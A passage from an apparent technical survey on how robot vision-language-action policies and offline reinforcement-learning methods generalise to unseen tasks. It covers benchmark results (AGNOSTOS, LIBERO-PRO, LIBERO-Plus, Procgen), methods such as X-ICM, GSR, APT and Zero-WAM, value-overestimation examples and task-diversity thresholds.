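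Developers train both designs by behaviour cloning on examples that combine camera images, an instruction and a recorded action. They usually start with a large collection of demonstrations from many robots, then fine-tune on demonstrations from the robot and setting they care about.

The vision-language model is the main reason to expect transfer. Suppose a robot has learned to put cups in a sink, and someone asks it to put an aubergine there. The vision-language model already connects the word with the vegetable's appearance, so the robot only has to apply a familiar movement to a different object. This knowledge helps less if the request is to unscrew a lid and no recording contains a twisting motion, because images and text don't include motor commands.

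Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GAE*, point out that intensive fine-tuning on limited robot data can also make a vision-language model lose some of the general abilities that were supposed to transfer. The language in robot data is repetitive too. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA training datasets in which fewer than 2 per cent of the instructions were linguistically unique.

### Twenty-three unseen tasks

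*Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025) introduced AGNOSTOS, a benchmark in the robot-arm simulator RLBench. It provides 200 demonstrations of each of 18 training tasks and tests models on 23 others without further training. Thirteen of the test tasks (Level 1) share some objects or movements with the training tasks, while the other ten (Level 2) share neither. Each model had 75 attempts at each task.

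The benchmark covers three families of model: those trained only on the 18 tasks, those that first learned from videos of people, and "foundation" models built on large robot datasets or on vision-language models. The table shows the best performer in each family, followed by two versions of X-ICM, the paper's own method:

| Model | Earlier training | Level 1 | Level 2 | All 23 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
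| PerAct | None | 19.0% | 7.6% | 14.0% |
| D4R-Align | Videos of people | 14.5% | 10.7% | 12.8% |
| π0 | Robot data and a vision-language model | 21.7% | about 12% | 17.5% |
| X-ICM, 7 billion parameters | Language model | 28.6% | 16.9% | 23.5% |
| X-ICM, 72 billion parameters | Language model | 37.6% | 20.3% | 30.1% |

Despite its large-scale pretraining, OpenVLA, a well-known open-source VLA, scored 13.6 per cent, slightly less than PerAct, which had no such pretraining.

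The averages also combine very uneven results. π0 succeeded in 85.3 per cent of attempts at a task with a fridge but never succeeded at tasks with a toilet and an umbrella. Its Level 2 score comes mostly from one task with a USB device, where it succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time, compared with an average of less than 3 per cent on the other nine Level 2 tasks. Most of the other models also did well on the USB task, so it was probably much easier than the rest.

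X-ICM prompts an ordinary language model with demonstrations of *other* tasks. It works in three steps:

1. A separate network, trained to predict how a scene will look when a task is finished, finds the 18 training demonstrations most similar to the new task.
2. The program writes each demonstration as text: the instruction, the grid coordinates of every object, and a list of gripper poses with seven numbers each.
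3. It adds the new instruction and the new object positions. The language model continues the pattern with a list of poses, which the robot carries out.

In simulation, X-ICM received the true positions of the objects, while π0 had to infer them from camera images. X-ICM's lead over π0 therefore does not show that it is a better complete robot system. A closer comparison is VoxPoser, an earlier method that also uses language models to plan movements. The smaller X-ICM beat VoxPoser by 7.9 percentage points.

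Choosing relevant demonstrations accounts for part of X-ICM's success. When demonstrations were chosen at random, the larger version's success rate fell from 30.1 to 25.2 per cent. The choice of language model mattered more, with average success rates ranging from 9.5 to 23.5 per cent among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Familiar tasks with small changes

Scores on AGNOSTOS are low, whereas many VLAs score above 90 per cent on LIBERO. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard LIBERO test repeats the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and goals and only slight changes to the objects' starting positions. A policy can therefore do well by reproducing the movements it learned in training.

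Their own benchmark changes one thing at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. When the objects moved or the task changed, success fell to zero or near zero in most cases. The main exception was π0.5, which succeeded 38 per cent of the time in the Goal suite after the objects moved.

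In one training task, the robot had to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper where the bottle had been. When they changed the instruction to "xxx", it made almost the same movements as before.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies replay memorised movements. The trials with missing and displaced objects strongly support this. The nonsense instruction is weaker evidence because that scene always came with the same task in training.

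Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for two of them, which scored 94.2 and 97.1 per cent on the unchanged tasks. The last column is a newer model, MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026):

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% | 69.7% |
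| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 66.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 84.0% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 82.1% |

New wording lowered success by an average of 25.3 percentage points across the ten models, the second-smallest loss of the seven. Fei and colleagues suspected that the models made little use of the instructions' wording. They gave OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, a blank instruction, and its success in LIBERO's Object suite hardly changed. They also asked models for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots still tended to go for the original object.

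They report that blank instructions significantly reduced performance only in the Long suite, which is puzzling because the scene does not reveal the task in the Goal suite either.

Newer models are less fragile. MCF-Proto describes movements relative to what the robot currently observes instead of in fixed world coordinates, which helps most when the camera or the starting pose changes. According to *RoboSeed* (2026), a version of the ABot-M0 model succeeded in 96.75 per cent of attempts on LIBERO and 80.03 per cent of the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus, without training on any of them. When the instructions were reworded, its success rate was 83.86 per cent.

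Making a policy robust to visual changes does not necessarily make it robust to changes in instructions. The method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) greatly improves visual robustness but leaves the policy weak when the instruction or the robot's starting pose changes.

### Rewording an instruction

In scenes with several possible tasks, rewording does far more damage. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested three VLAs on the ten tasks of LIBERO's Goal suite, which all share a scene. The 4,092 test episodes kept the trained tasks and changed only the wording, much like replacing "turn on the stove" with "switch the stove on". The last column shows their remedy, GSR:

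| Model | Original wording | New wording | New wording with GSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.8% | 70.9% |
| SmolVLA | 72.0% | 4.5% | 49.1% |
| π0.5 | 93.0% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

These policies do use their instructions. When Yin and Zhang gave the instruction for a different task to the vision-language part of a modified π0.5, success fell from 75.6 to 2.9 per cent. For the smaller models in particular, an instruction seems to work like a label that selects a trained task, and a small change to it can stop it from working.

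To find where the meaning gets lost, Yin and Zhang then compared the actions a model produced for a reworded instruction with its actions for all ten original instructions in the same situation. The closest match was the correct task 68 per cent of the time for VLA-Adapter, 52 per cent for SmolVLA and 94 per cent for π0.5, against 10 per cent for guessing. So the model's actions often still matched the right task even when the robot failed.

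In a second experiment, Yin and Zhang ran VLA-Adapter with new wording but replaced the language model's output, just before the last block of the action network, with the output for the original wording. Success rose from 60 to 96 per cent. Apparently, new wording shifts the internal features slightly, and the action network has learned to respond only to the features it received in training.

Grounded semantic re-binding (GSR) passes the instruction through T5, a frozen language model that does not see the camera images, and trains the action network from scratch with T5's output. In VLA-Adapter and SmolVLA, GSR also replaces the instruction in the original language input with the fixed sentence "perform the task", so that input can no longer influence the choice of task. Without this replacement, adding T5 to VLA-Adapter raised success only from 46.8 to 47.3 per cent.

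Yin and Zhang blame the architecture and think that adding more varied language to the training data is an inefficient solution. Their results for π0.5 suggest that broad training also helps. That model was trained on a much larger and more varied dataset, lost far less performance when instructions were reworded, and gained only two points from GSR.

They also built a small model, ParaVLA, that processes images and language separately until the final action network. On a set of 100 episodes, it succeeded 92 per cent of the time with the original wording and 91 per cent with new wording, but on the full set of reworded instructions it succeeded only 72.5 per cent of the time. In a pilot with a real arm and six tasks in one scene, VLA-Adapter always made the same movement and never succeeded. With GSR, it succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts with the original wording and 40 per cent with new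 wording. None of these tests included a new task.

### Naming a different target

*APT* addresses a harder problem, in which the instruction names an object that the policy never had to handle in that scene. It attributes the difficulty to the action expert, which normally starts with random weights. With so little variety in the instructions, the untrained expert quickly learns to rely on images. Meanwhile, its errors also change the weights of the vision-language model and damage that model's knowledge of language.

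The remedy for policies that ignore language has two stages. In the first, the action expert trains on images and actions without instructions, while the vision-language model stays frozen. The second adds layers that take the instruction as input and trains the whole policy. Because the expert can already control the arm by then, it should have less to learn from images, so language should have more influence on what it learns and training should do less damage to the vision-language model.

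Two of the LIBERO-PRO tests provide the main comparison. One swaps the positions of objects, and the other asks for a different object in the same scene. These are the average success rates over the four suites:

| Model | Swapped positions | Different object |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA and π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT, action errors do not update the vision-language model | 20% | 18% |
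| APT, the whole policy trains together | 27% | 28% |

π0.5 coped with some changes of position but almost never with a new target. LangForce had the opposite weakness, perhaps because it makes the policy depend so heavily on the instruction that it neglects the layout. APT improved on both, but its best version still failed in nearly three out of four attempts. Its average also depends on the Spatial suite, where it succeeded 62 per cent of the time in both tests. In the other three suites, its scores were between 10 and 24 per cent.

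On a simulated pick-and-place benchmark, adding the first stage raised the same architecture's success rate from 56 to 84 per cent with unseen objects, and from 34 to 58 per cent with unseen objects in unseen surroundings. Without the first stage, preventing the action expert's errors from changing the vision-language model raised success with unseen objects only from 56 to 58 per cent.

### A human video as the prompt

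An instruction can leave out details such as the order of the steps or exactly where an object should end up. A video of a person doing the task shows these things, though the person's hands differ from the robot's grippers. In *Zero-WAM*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a policy that can take either kind of prompt.

Zero-WAM is based on a video generator. At each stage, it predicts a short chunk of video showing what the robot's cameras should see next, then works out which motor commands would produce that video. The part that chooses the commands receives only the predicted robot video, the robot's history and any instruction, so the human video can affect the robot's actions only by changing the prediction.

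Training requires pairs of human and robot recordings of the same task. Few exist, so the researchers generated the human videos. For each selected robot recording, one AI model described the task, another edited the first frame to show a scene with a person's hands, and a third produced the video. A final check removed videos that were physically implausible or showed the wrong task. This produced 74,200 pairs covering 8,600 tasks. Many of the videos differ from the robot recording in background, objects or viewpoint, so the policy cannot simply copy positions from the video.

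The policy could still learn to ignore the human video. If the gripper is moving towards a cup, the next chunk will probably show it closer to the cup, whatever the task is. But several chunks later, the cup may be on a plate or in a basket, and the recent past is not enough to predict which. Zero-WAM is therefore also trained to predict four chunks from further in the future. The small networks that make these predictions do not receive the human video as input. They can only get information about it from the main network's internal features, so training them to predict accurately also trains the main network to store the relevant information there. The researchers remove these small networks after training.

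Zero-WAM was trained on 43 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator for two-armed robots, and tested on seven others. It succeeded in 46.95 per cent of attempts at the seven unseen tasks, compared with 17.45 per cent for LingBot-VA, an earlier video-action model that received written instructions. Zero-WAM did better on every task. It placed an empty cup in 84.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 42.3 per cent for LingBot-VA, and opened a microwave in 59.0 per cent, compared with 29.3 per cent. Zero-WAM stacked three blocks in only 9 per cent of attempts, and LingBot-VA never did.

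Comparisons between versions show that the video is only one reason for the improvement:

| Version | Prompt | Average on the seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the 43 tasks | Text | 10.98% |
| Trained only on the 43 tasks | Video | 36.36% |
| Large-scale pretraining | Text | 39.44% |
| Large-scale pretraining, no future-chunk objective | Video | 28.55% |
| Full Zero-WAM | Video | 46.95% |

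Replacing text with video added 25 points without large-scale pretraining, but only 7.5 points with it. Zero-WAM's text version already beat LingBot-VA by 22 points, so most of Zero-WAM's lead does not depend on the human video. Most of the text version's robot data came from collections that LingBot-VA also used, but Zhou, Zhang and colleagues attribute its better result to sampling the data by task, so that a few heavily recorded tasks do not dominate.

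The version without the future-chunk objective did worse than the text version. This would make sense if it had learned to ignore the video, because the tests with video prompts include no written instruction, so a policy that ignores the video can only use the scene.

The seven tasks were not in the RoboTwin training data, but the pretraining collections cover thousands of tasks and may include similar ones. The test videos were artificial, generated from robot recordings in RoboTwin, whereas in practice a person would have to film the task.

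### New objects and new skills on real robots

On real robots, the clearest successes involve familiar skills with new objects or surroundings. *APT* compares its policy with π0.5 after fine-tuning both on 30 demonstrations of each task. The robot had to pick up a named object and put it in or on a named container:

| Test | π0.5 | APT |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| New objects | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
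| New objects and containers | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| New objects, containers and surroundings | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

APT's policy succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts even when the object, the container and the surroundings were all new. A vision-language model was supposed to provide this kind of transfer. The movement, picking something up and putting it down, was the same as in the demonstrations.

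Liu and colleagues go further in separating the two kinds of knowledge. Their vision-language model reads the instruction and marks a few points in space that the gripper should pass through. A separate action expert turns these points into a complete movement. It receives the shapes of nearby surfaces but no colours or instruction, so it can serve many tasks without retraining. They fine-tuned the vision-language model in one simulator and used it without adaptation in another, where the skills were the same and it performed about as well as an expert policy.

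Zero-WAM's trials on a real two-armed robot also used new arrangements of trained skills. The robot had 30 attempts at each of three kinds of task. Zero-WAM received a human video, and LingBot-VA received a detailed written description:

| Task | LingBot-VA | Zero-WAM |
|---|---|---|
| Putting an object in a container | 13 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Moving three objects in a given order | 3 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
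| Inserting two table legs in chosen holes | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

For a single object, the difference of three successes could easily be chance. Zero-WAM's advantage was larger when the order of the steps mattered, and a video shows that order directly. The robot's training demonstrations included all three skills. The new elements were objects, containers, orders and combinations of legs and holes.

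Policies often fail to combine familiar skills, which is a small step towards new-kind tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that a policy could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but consistently failed when one instruction included both. *APT* includes a similar test on a real robot, with two tasks that π0.5 and APT's policy could each perform more than 80 per cent of the time. Both policies did well when the instructions came one after the other, even in unfamiliar wording. When a single prompt contained both tasks, π0.5 almost always failed. It tended to continue with the first task, trying to put every object into the storage box. APT's policy usually moved on to the second task, though it sometimes did so before finishing the first.

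## Coverage and quality of the offline data

Whatever form the prompt takes, the policy learns its behaviour from the recordings. These are incomplete even for the training tasks, so the policy faces distribution shift before it is given any new task.

### How an unrecorded action gets a high value

Suppose a robot runs in strides of any length from 0 to 1. A stride of up to 0.8 earns a reward of twice its length and returns the robot to the same posture. A longer stride makes the robot fall, which earns nothing and ends the episode. The offline data contains only strides of 0.4 and 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that always repeats the 0.6 stride earns a discounted return of 1.2/(1 − 0.9) = 12.

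The learner moves its estimate for each recorded stride towards the reward plus 0.9 times the highest estimate for the next stride. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these updates apply only to recorded actions, so the estimates for all other actions come from the network's generalisation. Suppose the network fits a straight line and its first estimates are correct for a robot that sticks to recorded strides: 11.6 for the 0.4 stride and 12 for the 0.6 stride. The line then gives a stride of 1.0 the highest estimate, 12.8, although its true return is 0.

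The next update uses 12.8 as the value of what follows, which raises the estimate for the 0.6 stride to 1.2 + 0.9 × 12.8 = 12.72. The line also rises, to 13.52 at a stride of 1.0, and the update after that uses this figure. The estimates eventually settle at 19.2 for the 0.6 stride and 20 for the 1.0 stride. No run that begins with a 0.6 stride can return more than 15.6, so the error has spread to an action that is in the data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes this spread to bootstrapping, which means updating one estimate from another.

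### What caution costs

Keeping the policy close to the recorded strides limits the error. The table shows the result for different limits on how far it may go beyond 0.6:

| Allowed distance | Stride chosen | Estimated return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 20 | 0 |

The robot never finds the better stride of 0.8 if it has no freedom, but it falls if it has too much. The learner has no safe way to choose a limit on that freedom because the recordings do not show where the line stops being accurate.

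Offline methods apply this caution in different ways. TD3+BC adds a behaviour-cloning term to the policy's objective (*Expert or not?*, 2025). Conservative Q-learning (CQL) uses a penalty that can make value estimates too pessimistic (*When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, 2026). Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns only from recorded actions and corresponds to the first row of the table. *Doubly Mild Generalization* considers such methods too conservative when the data lack the best actions.

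In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to separate useful unrecorded actions from harmful ones. Their method predicts the state that an unfamiliar action would lead to. It penalises the action if that state is also unfamiliar, or has a lower value than the state reached by the best familiar action. Otherwise it gives the action a bonus. In the example, a stride of 0.8 would earn the bonus because it leads back to the usual running posture, while a stride of 1.0 leads to a fall. However, the prediction model learns from the same recordings, so it might not predict the fall. Wang and colleagues report the largest gains on suboptimal datasets, training and evaluating on the same task.

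### When a new task needs rare actions

A single-task dataset is likely to contain some useful actions because the behaviour policy was usually attempting the task. This reasoning doesn't apply to a new task, since no behaviour policy was attempting it when the data was recorded.

Suppose there are 20 training tasks with 10,000 recorded strides each. One stride in a thousand is accidentally 0.8 long, and the rest are short. A new task requires running steadily with strides of 0.8, and the prompt identifies it perfectly. A cloned policy will still take a long stride only about once in a thousand, because long strides were no more common in any training task. A policy with value estimates for many rewards, as in zero-shot reinforcement learning, can make more use of the 200 long strides in the combined data. But if the accidents are independent, the expected number of consecutive pairs of long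 strides is only 200,000 × 0.001² = 0.2, so the data probably don't show what happens on the second long stride.

A penalty on rare actions can make transfer worse. It lowers the estimate for the long stride in all 20 training tasks, and the network may carry that low estimate over to the new task. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) shows that the pattern of caution matters more than the amount, so less caution would not necessarily improve transfer.

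In the test problem, a two-jointed arm reaches for the centre of a circle. Its shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle during training and anywhere on the circle during testing. The correct movement is the same from every point, apart from the rotation. The networks were trained directly on value estimates that were deliberately too low. A network could learn the symmetry however large the errors were, as long as they followed the same pattern at all four points. If the pattern differed between points, the network learned differences that do not exist. With errors of up to 1, about the size of the best possible return, both kinds of network performed perfectly from the training points. From new points, the network trained with symmetrical errors scored 0.99 and the other scored 0.68.

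In real offline learning, the pattern of errors depends on which states and actions each task's recordings happen to cover. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore tried to impose the symmetry during training. They recorded data from one shoulder position and made rotated copies. One version of IQL trained on the copies as extra data. Another had an added *consistency loss*, which penalises the policy for responding differently to an observation and its rotated copy. These are the scores from new positions:

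| Training data | No copies | Copies as extra data | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The consistency loss helped most when the data were imperfect. It works only if engineers know the symmetry in advance, and few robot tasks differ only by a rotation.

### Conditioning on a high return

The Decision Transformer avoids value estimates by cloning each action together with the return that followed it. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that this produces with unlimited data:

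π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here g is the target return, β is the behaviour policy, and P(g | s, a) is the probability that the behaviour policy collects g after taking action a in state s. The method thus favours recorded actions that often came before the target return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that it works under three conditions:

- Return coverage: from every starting state, at least a fraction α of the behaviour policy's episodes achieve the target return.
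- Near-determinism: an action leads to something other than its usual reward and next state with probability at most ε.
- Consistency: after each step, the target falls by exactly the reward received.

The policy's expected return is then below the target by at most ε(1/α + 2)H², where H is the number of steps. If the environment is deterministic, ε is 0 and any positive α is enough, so a target equal to the best possible return produces an optimal policy. The Decision Transformer meets the third condition by subtracting each reward from its target. Prompt-DT's target of 0 for the running robot does not meet the first condition, because practically no recorded episode achieves it.

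A policy conditioned on a high target return can choose badly when outcomes are random. Suppose a player can take a certain reward of 0.99 or buy a lottery ticket that pays 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. In a dataset of 1,000 recordings, 500 players took the certain reward and 500 bought tickets, five of which won. The player bought a ticket in every recording with a return of 1. A policy trained on this data and given a target return of 1 therefore always buys a ticket, and earns 0.01 on average instead of 0.99.

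A target of 0.99 would fix this case, but sometimes no target works. Suppose a good machine pays 1 with probability 0.99 and a bad machine pays 1 with probability 0.01. Of 10,000 recorded players, 100 chose the good machine and 9,900 the bad one. Each machine produced 99 wins, so a policy with a target of 1 picks each half the time. With a target of 0, it nearly always picks the bad machine. A method that estimates average returns would compare 0.99 with 0.01 and choose the good machine. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) proves that policies of this type can reliably achieve only goals that do not depend on the environment's randomness.

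Even in a deterministic environment, good returns may be too rare in the data for a return-conditioned policy to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a deterministic example in which the number of recordings needed grows tenfold with every two extra steps. They also trained policies on random walks across a plane, where each step gave a reward of 1 in a goal region and −1 in a ring around it. The walks usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so few or none had a positive return, and the return-conditioned policies never achieved one. When the reward instead rose smoothly towards the goal, these policies did well, but IQL did better.

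Return conditioning also cannot, in general, *stitch* trajectories, which means combining the good parts of different recordings. Suppose some recordings go from a kitchen to a hall but never reach the front door, for a return of 0, while others start in the hall and reach the front door, for a return of 1. No recording that starts in the kitchen has a return of 1, so the policy was never trained on a target of 1 there. A value-based method learns that the hall is valuable and that one action in the kitchen leads to it. Stitching could determine whether a policy succeeds on an unseen task that combines familiar segments.

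### Imitation and value learning on unseen levels

Value-based methods should therefore do better than imitation whenever the data are imperfect. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You et al., 2024) tested whether this holds in new environments. Most of its experiments used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels. The levels of a game share a reward function but differ in layout, appearance and dynamics. The policies were trained on 200 levels of each game and tested on new ones. They received no separate prompt, because the screen shows the level.

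The expert dataset had a million transitions per game from an agent trained with PPO, a standard online method. In the mixed dataset, half the data came from an earlier version of that agent, which performed half as well. Behaviour cloning had the best overall score on unseen levels with both datasets, ahead of three value-based methods (BCQ, CQL and IQL), the Decision Transformer and a similar transformer without a target return. None of these offline methods matched PPO, which had trained for 25 million steps.

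The overall score hides large differences between games. These are average returns on unseen levels after training on expert data:

| Game | Behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bossfight | 5.9 | 0.5 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Fruitbot | 21.2 | 13.6 | 17.0 | 25.2 |
| Starpilot | 17.7 | 10.7 | 22.4 | 22.9 |
| Climber | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
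| Miner | 7.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

At least one value-based method beat cloning in Bossfight, Fruitbot, Starpilot and Bigfish, and the same four games were the exceptions with mixed data. The frequency of rewards may partly explain this. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) chose other Procgen games because their rewards are sparse and earlier offline methods had done badly on them.

Mediratta and colleagues suggest that value-based methods transfer poorly because they avoid actions missing from the data and so behave badly in unfamiliar states. They did not test this explanation, and their results show that much of the problem arises before any transfer. In Miner, CQL scored 7.0 on its training levels, compared with 12.4 for cloning. Averaged over all games, the drop from training to test levels was similar for every method. When they trained and tested on a single level with mixed data, the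 value-based methods matched or beat cloning in most games. The value-based methods therefore seem to have had difficulty learning many levels at once.

The Decision Transformer had a different problem. In Miner, it scored 11.4 on training levels but 1.5 on new ones. Its target return was five times the highest return in the data, which violates the return-coverage condition, but the transformer without a target did just as badly. Both transformers take the episode's history as input, which the work on self-delusion showed can mislead an imitator.

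Mediratta and colleagues also used WebShop, a simulated online shop where a written instruction describes the product to buy, which is closer to the prompt-conditioned setting. After training on human demonstrations for 398 instructions, behavioural cloning again had a higher average score and success rate than BCQ and CQL on 500 new instructions.

More varied data helped every method. With the dataset fixed at a million expert transitions, increasing the number of Procgen levels from 200 to 100,000 clearly improved returns on unseen levels. Keeping 200 levels and collecting ten times as many transitions raised returns only slightly on both training and test levels.

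### Results since 2024

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison with teams of agents in four simulated environments. The tasks differed in features such as the number of agents and the layout of a warehouse, and the policies had to infer the task from their observations. The data came from the full training runs of an online learner. Three versions of the same network trained by cloning, by CQL and by another value-based method called Oryx. On this scale, 1 is the online learner's return on the same task:

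| Unseen tasks | Cloning | CQL | Oryx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots (RWARE) | 0.415 | 0.620 | 0.587 |
| Foraging (LBF) | 0.797 | 0.562 | 0.803 |
| Joining points on a grid (Connector) | 0.775 | 0.668 | 0.852 |
| Combat (SMAX) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| All test tasks | 0.718 | 0.697 | 0.752 |

In every environment, the best method was value-based (either CQL or Oryx), but its lead was clear only in RWARE and Connector. Cloning therefore does not always transfer best, but neither value-based method was reliably better, since CQL did much worse than cloning in foraging and Oryx did much worse in combat.

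Hidaoui and colleagues attribute the disagreement to data quality because, they say, the earlier study used only expert data. This can't be the full explanation, because Mediratta and colleagues found the same ranking with mixed data. The type of mixture may matter, since a full training run contains many levels of skill and the Procgen mixture contained only two. The training procedure also differed. Hidaoui and colleagues gave every task equal weight in each batch and trained the value estimates by classification, which prevents tasks with large rewards from dominating. *Offline Q-learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* had found that a similar loss, together with other design changes, let value-based learning benefit from larger networks across 40 Atari games.

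On diversity, the two studies agree. In RWARE, more transitions from the same tasks improved performance on those tasks but not on unseen ones, while adding tasks improved both the variety of the data and the results on unseen tasks. Hidaoui and colleagues give a bound that fits this pattern:

loss on a new task ≤ ε + 2L · d

The loss is the shortfall from the best possible return, and ε is the largest such shortfall on any training task. The distance from the new task to the nearest training task, measured by differences in rewards and dynamics, is d. L is the most that any policy's return can change per unit of distance. More recordings of the same tasks can reduce only ε, but adding a well-chosen task to the training data reduces d. The bound is not very informative for tasks that differ abruptly, because L is then very large.

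### Expert, mixed and random data

More skilful demonstrations do not necessarily lead to better performance on unseen tasks. Hidaoui and colleagues split the RWARE data into the first two-thirds and the last third of each training run. The later, more skilful data improved performance on the training tasks but brought only marginal gains on unseen ones. The early data gave the worst results on both. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) found that varied demonstrations helped generalisation more than near-optimal ones, though its agents also trained online.

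Including data from a wide range of skill levels does not guarantee the right kind of variety. Mediratta and colleagues sampled up to 10 million transitions from the PPO agent's entire training record. Every offline method trained on this data scored close to or below zero on their normalised scale, even on the training levels. Poor data alone is unlikely to explain this, because the record also includes the agent's good later episodes. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that sparse samples from many versions of an agent leave too many states uncovered.

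Random data have the widest range of actions in familiar states but rarely reach the states that a skilled policy needs. The Prompt-DT experiments showed that cloning gains little from such data, and the forward-backward method lost most of its score when random actions replaced deliberate exploration. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022), a policy trained on random data performed no worse when the simulated walking or running robot changed. This result is evidence of robustness but not of skill, and the paper leaves open how to handle dynamics that the data do not contain.

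Value-based learning has the advantage when the data include both good and bad choices in similar states, the rewards distinguish them, and the recordings overlap enough to be stitched together. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that value-based methods won by a wide margin in simulated mazes with data from highly random behaviour. With only 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, the Decision Transformer did best and TD3+BC was unstable. The value-based methods improved with 5,000 expert trajectories.

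Robot datasets usually resemble the pen demonstrations because, as "When Life Gives You BC" observes, successful demonstrations are easier to collect than large amounts of varied, imperfect behaviour. This helps explain why most VLAs rely on cloning. According to "Deep Reinforcement Learning", if a value-based method can't beat cloning, either the data lack the information needed for improvement or the method is overfitting its value estimates. Developers who want transfer need to make that comparison on unseen tasks, because the ranking in Procgen changed between one level and many.

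## How many training tasks are needed

In Procgen and in the multi-agent warehouse, adding tasks to the training data improved transfer far more than adding recordings of the same tasks. How many tasks a policy needs depends on whether its network memorises the training tasks and uses the prompt to pick among them, or learns a general rule for inferring the right behaviour from the prompt. Both solutions can fit the training data well, but memorisation works on a new task only if that task resembles a memorised one.

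### Storing tasks or learning a rule

A problem of predicting a single number shows the difference. Each task is a slope w, and the prompt consists of pairs (x, y) with y = wx plus noise of variance 0.25. The network has to predict y for a new x. Suppose training includes only two tasks, with slopes −1 and +1, and the network then receives a single pair, x = 2 and y = 0.8, from a new task with slope 0.4.

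A network that stores tasks compares this pair with both slopes. Slope +1 predicts 2, which is off by 1.2, and slope −1 predicts −2, which is off by 2.8. With this much noise, the odds are about 360,000 to 1 in favour of +1, so the network answers as if the slope were 1. More pairs increase these odds without correcting the answer.

A network that has learned a rule might instead compute

w ≈ Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25)

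This is *ridge regression*, a version of least squares that pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. It gives 0.38 from one pair and 0.398 from ten pairs like it. On the training tasks, however, it does slightly worse than the network that stores them. Given the pair (2, 2), ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.94, while the network outputs 1.

Training loss therefore favours storing whenever the number of training tasks is finite. The ideal policy derived earlier, a mixture of the training tasks' behaviour policies, is the storing solution, so a network that learns the general rule has to deviate from it.

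### The task-count threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea that this departure needs a minimum number of tasks. They trained transformers on different numbers of tasks. Each task was a list of eight random weights, and the transformer had to predict a weighted sum of eight inputs from up to 16 noisy examples. They compared the predictions with those of the best storing solution and of ridge regression.

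These are regression problems, not control problems, because the network takes no actions and its predictions don't affect its next inputs. The task counts therefore can't be applied directly to robots, though the two kinds of solution may well be the same.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the storing solution and did badly on new tasks, including those halfway between two training tasks. Transfer can therefore fail even within the training range when there are few tasks. With 1,024 tasks, the networks did better than the storing solution on these halfway tasks but worse than ridge regression. With 32,768, they matched ridge regression, while the best storing solution was still clearly worse on new tasks, so dense coverage by stored tasks doesn't fully explain the networks' success.

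Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by changing the amount of data per task. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, more data made the predictions less like ridge regression and harmed transfer. From 32,768 tasks upwards, more data made the predictions more like ridge regression and improved transfer.

The threshold also depended on the problem and the network:

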